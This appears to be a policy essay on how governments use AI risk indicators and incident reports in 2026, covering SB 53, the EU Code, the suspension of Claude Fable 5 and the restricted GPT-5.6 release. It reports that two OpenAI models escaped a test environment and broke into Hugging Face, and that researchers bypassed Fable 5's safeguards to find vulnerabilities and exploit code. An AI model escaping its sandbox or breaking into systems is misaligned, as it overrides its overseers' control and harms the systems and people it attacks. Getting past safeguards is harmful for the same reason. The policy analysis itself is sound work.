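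One incident shows why the definition of a reportable event matters. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

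SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to cases involving death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. It also covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the law. The EU's Code, by contrast, lists serious cyberattacks among the events developers must report within five days.

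California is due to start publishing yearly anonymised summaries of reported incidents in 2027. Anyone who used the totals as an indicator of AI safety would miss cases like this one, and events that could have been worse give the most useful warnings. An air monitor would have the same fault if it switched on only after someone had gone to hospital.

According to Moses, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies on 18 September to prepare recommendations on wider incident reporting, mandatory independent verification and emergency shutdowns.

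### The order against Claude Fable 5

The strongest government action of the year came from outside these laws. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models. It asked companies for access 30 days before general release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations.

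On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

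Anthropic's response, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks. Every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic nevertheless trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

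Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. In the government's defence, the Center for AI Safety also fairly points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way round them would be a serious matter. One narrow bypass doesn't show that the safeguards as a whole were easy to defeat, but officials may not have known how narrow it was when they acted.

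### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to GPT-5.6 to around 20 firms whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release. After more testing by CAISI, the company announced that it would open the model to the public on 9 July.

The public had more evidence in this case. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports test results and says the flagship model was below the critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. The government asked for limits on a model that had not crossed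 its developer's published threshold, and no public document gives the result that would have satisfied officials.

Officials disagree about whether they made a decision. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed. A White House official replied that companies don't need permission and that the June order rules out mandatory licensing.

Both cases count as instrumental use, since information about what a model could do changed who was allowed to use it. In each case, an official read a report or a set of test results and made a judgement. No published indicator triggered the change, and outsiders could not predict what the next model would have to score.

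### Who can use an AI indicator, and when

American air law covers hundreds of areas, so a state that feels unfairly treated can point to others with the same pollution reading. Only a few companies build frontier models, and each decision names one of them, which makes it hard to separate a judgement about safety from a judgement about the company. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of hostility to Anthropic. Without published evidence or a standard set in advance, the government can't easily show that the Fable 5 order had no political motive, though the removal doesn't show that it had one.

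Anthropic is drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models can do the same. Because the companies that would have to follow the standard are writing it, a government would want to test it on past cases before adopting it. The government should also avoid averaging the four scores, because a very dangerous technique could then get a moderate score just because it is hard to find.

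Secrecy reduces the number of people who can use or correct an indicator. New Zealand's scientists could challenge their prime minister because anyone could examine the EPI. A few days after the June executive order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Senator Ted Budd asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The ban was either incomplete or brief, since NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists an assessment of a Chinese model published in mid-June.

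Publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep it secret. But the government could have published the test conditions and said whether weaker models could do the same. Outsiders could then have judged whether the Fable 5 order was proportionate.

The speed of releases also matters. American regulators collect three years of particle readings before deciding that an area has broken the annual limit, whereas the government restricted Fable 5 three days after it became public. An indicator meant to affect a model's release has to reach officials beforehand, when only the developer and its invited testers have seen the model. Newspapers, investors and legislators will nearly always get the figure after the release, but they can still use it to compare developers over several releases or to decide what the next law should require.
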